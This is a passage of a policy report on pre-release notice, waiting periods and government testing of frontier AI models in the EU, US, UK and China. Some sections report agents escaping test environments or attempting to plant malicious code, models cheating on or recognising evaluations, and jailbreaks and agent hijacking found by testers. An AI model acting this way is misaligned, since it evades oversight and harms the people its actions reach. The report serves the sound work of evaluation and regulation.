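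A developer that wanted to file late could still dispute when it "knew" by calling its plans provisional until training began. The Commission's guidelines make this a little harder by requiring the notice to include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to reply and doesn't treat silence as agreement. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can classify the model itself. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so the public should learn more than it did from the US survey of 2024.

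Article 52 imposes a notification-only duty. It does not stop the developer from training or releasing the model after sending the notice. The two weeks are the developer's deadline for filing, not a period for the Commission to object.

### When the safety report arrives

The Act also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not the Act, sets deadlines for sending the government a safety report before release. The Code is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way and is not bound by the Code's deadlines.

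The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Signatories must write two main documents. The Framework describes how a company tests its models, which levels of risk it recognizes and what safeguards each level needs. The Model Report gives a particular model's test results and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

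For a developer new to these duties, the dates could fall as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer commits to a training run of 10²⁶ operations |
| 15 March | Last day for the Article 52 notice |
| 12 April | Last day to confirm the Framework, four weeks after the notice |
| 19 April | Last day to give the Framework to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules |
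| 1 June to 24 October | Training on 20,000 chips |
| 29 November | Release, and the normal deadline for the Model Report |
| 20 December | Last day for the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay |

In this example the Commission learns about the model more than eight months before release, but might not see the full test results until three weeks after it. The Code lets a company submit the Model Report up to 15 business days after releasing the model if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The company must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes to the wider risks.

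One deadline looks more like a waiting period. A company must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release, and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Officials should therefore have the document at least a week before a company's first covered release. But they make no decision during that week, and the Code gives them no power to extend it. The rule would have little effect on a company whose Framework is already in place.

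The company also decides whether its model is safe enough. Under the European Code, it may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, using criteria it has written and justified itself. It designs much of the assessment, evaluates the results and submits its conclusions. Under the Senate bill of 2024, developers would have carried out a prescribed assessment and officials would have evaluated the results.

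Officials still get more than a company's conclusions, because the Model Report must include the results of every relevant evaluation and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The Code avoids the main weakness of the 1976 chemicals law by requiring companies to complete a full risk assessment before release.

The Code also requires forecasts. In its Framework, a company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. In the Model Report, it describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. For a government that wants time to prepare, these forecasts could be more useful than the Article 52 notice, which mainly shows that a model will be large.

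Similar rules apply to updates. A company that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its safety reasoning must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to share the updated report. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The company first judges for itself whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment, as it would for minor releases under most of the American proposals.

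The number of notices may grow quickly. The Code's chairs drafted it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update this threshold and expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### The powers in force since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.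 The Commission can therefore act against a model after release, but the model's availability is not automatically paused while the Commission decides.

Whether the European Commission can act before a model's release is disputed. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

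Under the EU guidelines for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes the legal duties as applying from then. Developers may be required to assess risks throughout training, but the AI Office will normally check only once the model is on the market. A court may have to decide when the duties begin.

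The AI Office first used its powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq describes one set about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, described the supervision before August as very cooperative. (His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he saw it from their side.)

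On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reported her saying that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, so the deadline doesn't start to run if the company never finds out.

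Virkkunen said that investigations were possible but that requests for information always came first. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized an open letter to the European Council, whose signatories urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU has too little capacity to verify. By late November the Commission had publicly only asked questions, so nobody yet knows how quickly it could act against a dangerous release.

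### Reports at release in US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same timing and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to wait between publishing the report and releasing the model. Both also require developers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy by trusting companies to manage risks and giving government bodies the means to check their claims.

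### China's filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since August 2023. Article 17 covers public services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. Before releasing such a service, the provider must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

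A company can offer a generative AI service to the public only once its filing with the CAC is complete, although the written rules alone would let it launch first. Article 17 refers to algorithm rules from 2022, under which a company files within ten working days after its service begins and the regulator has 30 working days to process a complete filing. For generative AI, regulators added a separate and much heavier procedure, in which the company applies through the CAC's local office. That office reviews the documents and may test the model before passing the case to the national office.

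The company does the security assessment using an official standard. The version published in February 2024 requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

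Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. A model could pass this test and still be very good at finding software flaws. The test is precise because the Chinese government has decided in some detail what a chatbot may say. Regulators elsewhere have no list as settled as this for the dangers they worry about in frontier models.

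The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review. Lawyers who prepare filings commonly tell clients to expect several months, but this is a rough guide because the CAC publishes no statistics on processing times. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, five and a half months later. Regulators were still writing the rules for most of that time, so the delay doesn't show how long a normal review takes.

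No provision lets a company launch if the regulator does not answer, so the filing works as an approval rule for public services. A company that builds its product on another company's filed model can usually complete a much simpler local registration instead.

The regime hasn't stopped companies from launching chatbots. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 238 of them that year. This is decent evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services before launch, at least when it has a fairly mechanical test. It is weaker evidence about the effect on frontier development, because the Interim Measures exempt companies from filing if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules also apply to services, so they don't clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights.

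### How often European rules delayed a release

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the research institute GovAI, provides the best available count of delayed releases. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and UK with its availability in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

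Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The total of 68 cases apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both markets. The study tentatively attributes 56 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

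The study's summary gives the length of only one delay. Anthropic released the Claude 3 Opus web app in the EU 71 days after the US, when the model ranked highest on an index of capabilities. European developers could still use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model. A typical delay could be much shorter or longer than 71 days, and an average would be hard to interpret because some models never arrived.

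Data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, appears to be the main cause. The EU and UK have similar laws, so the researchers attribute the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This is weak evidence of the Act's future effect, because its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the AI Office could not yet enforce them.

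We can't use these figures to estimate the burden of a fixed 30-day wait. A company worried about data protection law doesn't know when its legal risk will end, and may decide to skip a market. Under a notice-and-wait rule, it would know in advance when the wait would end, unless the government objected or extended the period. But the wait would apply to every covered release, including those that European rules didn't delay.

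The study's comparison with the US is another limitation. If a 30-day wait applied before a model's first release anywhere, customers in all three markets would get the model equally late, and the study's method would record no delay. The wait might add no delay if the developer needed a month for its own tests and could file at the start, but it would add the full 30 days if the model was ready to sell on the day of filing.

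*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should consider delays in access when designing AI rules. The study supports that advice, but it also found that delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or UK. The researchers suggest that clearer guidance from regulators, better legal preparation by companies and stronger commercial reasons to release widely may have helped. A fixed waiting period could also give developers certainty, but only if they knew which models it covered and when their notice counted as complete.

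## What government testers can learn in the weeks before a release

Whether a waiting period improves safety depends on what officials can learn before it ends. Britain has tested unreleased models since early 2024 and the United States since later that year, always with the developer's consent and without a fixed time limit. These tests are the best available evidence of what officials can learn in a few weeks, although neither government has published much about their timing.

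### The agreements

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in November 2023. That same month, leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models. The institute began pre-release tests within about three months, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration renamed that office CAISI in June 2025.

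On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major US developer now took part, though its list of five leaves out Meta. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That total includes tests done both before and after release. If the count began in August 2024, CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month. Each could be anything from a quick run of benchmarks to weeks of attacks by experts.

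Because access is voluntary, a developer can withhold a model from government testers. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations without first letting the British institute test it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the *Financial Times* as saying this had never happened before with a major model. Anthropic gave no reason. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in its own cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Ticong's (2026) *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, which may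 or may not be why the institute didn't test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Staff, money and access

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. In May 2024 it had just over 30 researchers. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal 2026. IFP also estimates that one technical employee costs roughly $350,000 a year in total, so CAISI's budget would pay for about 43 people if none of it went to computing time. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, since the British budget also covers grants and research on topics such as persuasion.

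The White House has asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it, and Sexton wants at least $100 million (*Check Before Launch*, 2026). CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Tom's Hardware reports that its previous director lasted four days, after White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

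Much of this money would go on staff, because testing a model properly is labor-intensive. IFP describes evaluators trying different software around a model to find the setup in which it performs best. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was faulty.

The kind of access matters as much as the number of staff. If a model refuses to help design a weapon, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is declining to share it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), Britain's AI Security Institute therefore asked for both the version of each model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful only" version that answers without refusing. Its testers also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further themselves, and talk regularly with the developer's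 evaluators.

Developers didn't always provide this. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's documents that the British testers had only shallow access to that model, and warned that users with more time might draw out abilities the testers had missed. CAISI now says that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. It can also test in classified settings, with help from TRAINS, an interagency group that, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

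### Three tests and what came of them

In October 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on practice tasks, looked for faults that might hold the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software. They then ran the full set of tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered the model's skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards.

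The model did significantly worse than human experts on most of the US testers' biology questions. But when given software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release on 22 October and published their report on 19 November. It isn't clear whether Anthropic changed anything in response. The institutes describe their access only as "a limited period". They wrote that more time, greater resources and more ways of setting up the model as an agent would support firmer conclusions.

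The work on OpenAI's products in 2025 had a clearer effect. The British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the testers probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain the classifiers that detect harmful requests. OpenAI has an interest in presenting this as a success, but CAISI also credited the joint work with concrete improvements, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

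CAISI's own testing is weaker evidence for pre-release checks. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and used that time to learn how the system worked. It found two serious flaws only later, in the released product. At first CAISI thought that attackers couldn't use them. Then its team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access evidently helped, but a waiting period before release would have ended before CAISI found the flaws.

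The testing of GPT-5.5, from April 2026, shows that testers can find a weakness quickly and still be unable to confirm that it has been fixed. The British institute developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. This took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times. But a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

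None of these accounts describes a developer postponing a release because of what a government found.

### How long an evaluation takes

In October 2024 the British institute published its own estimates, which are still the most specific public figures from a government tester. The institute starts with quick tests and moves to slower ones if the results are worrying or surprising.

| Level | What the testers do | Time |
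|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Work by hand to draw out abilities and try new attacks, with some help from outside experts | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Carry out full expert attacks, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards, so actual tests may have taken longer. The estimates also predate agents that can work through a simulated attack with dozens of steps.

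Even the short times depend on a lot of earlier work. Before it receives a model, the institute writes the tests, decides how to score them, measures how people or older models perform on them, and drafts the report with the results left blank. An agency that began this work on the day a notice arrived would spend most of a 30-day window getting ready.

The dates when testers got access to individual models are mostly missing from the public record. For example, the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model, but we do not know when the institute received it. Its report on GPT-5.5 came out on 30 April 2026 (Willison, 2026), a week after OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A publication date gives only a rough idea of when the work ended and no idea of when it began.

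### What a few weeks can miss

Results depend heavily on how much effort the testers put in. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the hardest test the model passed was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The testers limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money or time would probably have done better.

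The institute repeated this warning in July 2026, writing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" in a briefing summarized in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Cost also keeps the number of attempts low. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts when the institute tested it in May. The newer version may well be better, but with only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck.

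The original Mythos could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The two reports were only about a month apart, so anyone who relied on the first result to reassure a power station's operator would soon have been wrong.

Safeguards are just as hard to judge in a fixed time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but that for some kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Ten days without a successful attack could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the testers needed more time. Sexton notes that another company discovered a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 and alerted administration officials,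 who had played no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on this problem, which is known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when observed could pass every test of its conduct. In April 2026 the British institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite precautions. In July it reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while deliberately underperforming makes it look safer, so testers have to read the records of each attempt as well as the scores. Testers can also make tests more realistic. In 2025 the institute built coding exercises that four leading models could not reliably distinguish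 from ordinary use, but such exercises take time to build and may not fool the next generation of models.

Finally, even a long waiting period before the first release cannot replace later testing, because people keep adding to a model after its release. The Sonnet test showed how much a few software tools can matter. The British institute suggested in 2024 that models be tested again after a major update, when a developer connects new tools, or when outsiders discover better ways to use existing models.

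### What a short test does well

A prepared set of tests can quickly show whether a new model is much more capable than the last one. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other leading models on nine public benchmarks and one private test of translating programs from one programming language to another. Because CAISI can run the same tests on every model, it can identify the few models that deserve closer study. IFP expects such tests to last many years without major updates. That seems optimistic, at least for cyber tests, because the British institute already expects simulations without active defenders to become too easy.

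Outside testers can also check a developer's claims. Anthropic had refused to release Mythos to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world, a claim that also advertised the model. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

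Defenders could act on the same findings. The institute told organizations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. This is ordinary advice, but it came while few attackers could use the model. Early knowledge has to reach the people who need it, however, and IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending US critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic announced it.

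A short test is generally much better at proving a danger exists than at ruling one out. One successful attack is enough to justify an objection, but finding nothing in thirty days shows only that a particular team did not find a danger with the tools and budget it had.

### Fourteen, thirty and ninety days

The British estimates give a rough basis for judging the three waiting periods debated in 2026. In 14 days, a prepared agency could run light tests, check the results and share them with the developer. It might also find an easy jailbreak, as with GPT-5.5. If it found something worrying in the light tests, it would have little time left to investigate and almost none to check a fix.

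With 30 days, the agency could finish the light tests by about day 4 and a standard evaluation by day 18. Checking and writing up the results would take until day 25, leaving five days for the developer to fix any problem and for the agency to test again. That is enough time for a simple repair like the one OpenAI made in a day, but not for repeated rounds of attack and repair like those on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which went on for about three months. It also leaves little room for mistakes, since a configuration problem on day 26 could easily prevent the final check. A 30-day rule would therefore work better if the clock started only once the testers had working access.

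The longest window, 90 days, would allow an elevated evaluation of perhaps six weeks after the standard one, with about a month left for repairs. Few models would need that much time, but every developer would have to wait. Mythos improved within about a month, so if a developer kept training its model for 90 days, early test results would no longer apply to the released model. The developer could avoid this by stopping training, but it would then release an older model.

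Thirty days with an extension for worrying cases therefore seems a better fit than a single long period. The British institute's levels work similarly, since testers move to the next one only when the results justify it. Testers could also start early. OpenAI gave nearly 200 partners access to GPT-5.5 before its release, and a government could test during the same weeks without delaying the launch much. The British institute has considered doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the developer will release, though it says nobody has settled how similar the two must be.

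All of this assumes a well-staffed agency. CAISI might learn less in 90 days on its present budget than the British institute does in 30, and a burst of releases in one month would slow either agency. The estimates behind these judgements are also two years old. CAISI could improve on them without revealing any company's secrets by publishing the number of days between first access, first findings and release for each of its 40 or more evaluations.

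## The voluntary 30-day window of June 2026 and the holds that followed

President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order on his first day in office. Sixteen months later, on 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. By the end of that month, his officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third, without using the new order in either case.

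### Why the White House changed its mind

The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April. A few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and government users got access under a programme called Project Glasswing. The law firm HSF Kramer cites reports that the model found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Officials grew increasingly worried that hackers could use such a model to attack critical computer networks, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

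They disagreed about how far to go. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Arguments over how strict and how compulsory the programme should be then delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

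The administration does not appear to have explained why it chose 30 days of access, which falls between the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 that some industry officials wanted. The number matters less than it would in a notice-and-wait rule, because it limits how long officials may examine a model and doesn't require anyone to wait.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so developers have no right to know the threshold.

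The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. The 2024 Senate bill covered both dangers.

The agencies' other task was to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a developer would be able to do the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
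- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to select the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The order's 30-day window comes before a developer's planned release of a model to "other trusted partners", though many accounts describe it as coming before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes it as coming before the partner release, and gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to twenty banks and utilities on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October. Under the order, it would be invited to give the government access from 2 August, 30 days before the partners and 60 days before the public. The partner stage is meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers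 can use the model, but the order doesn't specify how long it should last.

The order also sets no default outcome for when the window expires and no procedure for objecting. If officials found something alarming on day 29, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require a delay. The arrangement is therefore even less demanding than a notification-only rule, because developers do not have to notify the government at all.

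Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This prevents officials from using the section as the basis for such a requirement, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had ignored the disclaimer could not sue them for breaking the order.

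The Congressional Research Service said the scheme might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

### The export controls on Fable 5

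On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both had already undergone government review. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

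At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop any foreign national from using either model. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

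Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad or shares them with foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company and product by letter, without first writing a public rule. The law firm HSF Kramer says the department increasingly uses these "is informed" letters, which it had earlier sent to Nvidia about chips bound for China. The firm believes nobody had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

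For foreign users this was an approval rule, since Anthropic could not serve them until the government agreed. It became a hold on the whole release only because the company couldn't separate foreigners from Americans. It also took effect after release, when customers already depended on the model. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access.

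The directive gave no specific reason. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the directive denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But the public technical evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem.

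Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Other officials had been worried enough about the old safeguards to stop the model.

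On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Some sources count 18 days, the length of the controls from 12 to 30 June, and others count the 19 days the public went without Fable 5.

The two sides described the settlement differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Under these, Anthropic said, it would give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models'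 safeguards. It would also send staff to work beside the testers and supply computing power for their tests. Some of this continued what Anthropic was already doing, but the company promised more than the June order called for.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, a source told Axios. The next day Axios reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like"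 capability and denied that the administration had suddenly become stricter.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) went further, reporting that the government had to approve each customer and that the launch was limited to about 20. OpenAI didn't specify whether it had shared this information to notify the government or to get its permission.

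The company accepted the limits as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. But it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people defending computer networks.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced that the public would get the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official disputed the account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

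This was legally correct, since nobody has identified a law that would have made OpenAI wait. But in practice OpenAI did wait for an answer. It limited its launch because the government asked, and widened it once government testers had done more work.

The hold also came at a later stage than the one the order describes. Under section 3, the government has its 30 days before the trusted partners get the model. The extra wait for GPT-5.6 came after the partners had the model and before the public did, and the order sets no time limit for that stage.

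### A framework few people have read

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents and said the government did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios anonymously.

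| Subject | What the order or a named official says | What unnamed sources say about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open models | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Who carries out the review | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices, with no single office in charge |
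| Protection of the model | "Appropriate" safeguards against leaks and misuse | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The security measures sound sensible and would address some of the worry about leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product. That reduces the risk of testing one model and releasing another, but it leaves developers less time to fix any problems the testers find.

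Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to defend on safety grounds because a developer can't recall them after release. Some officials may also have had doubts, since The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

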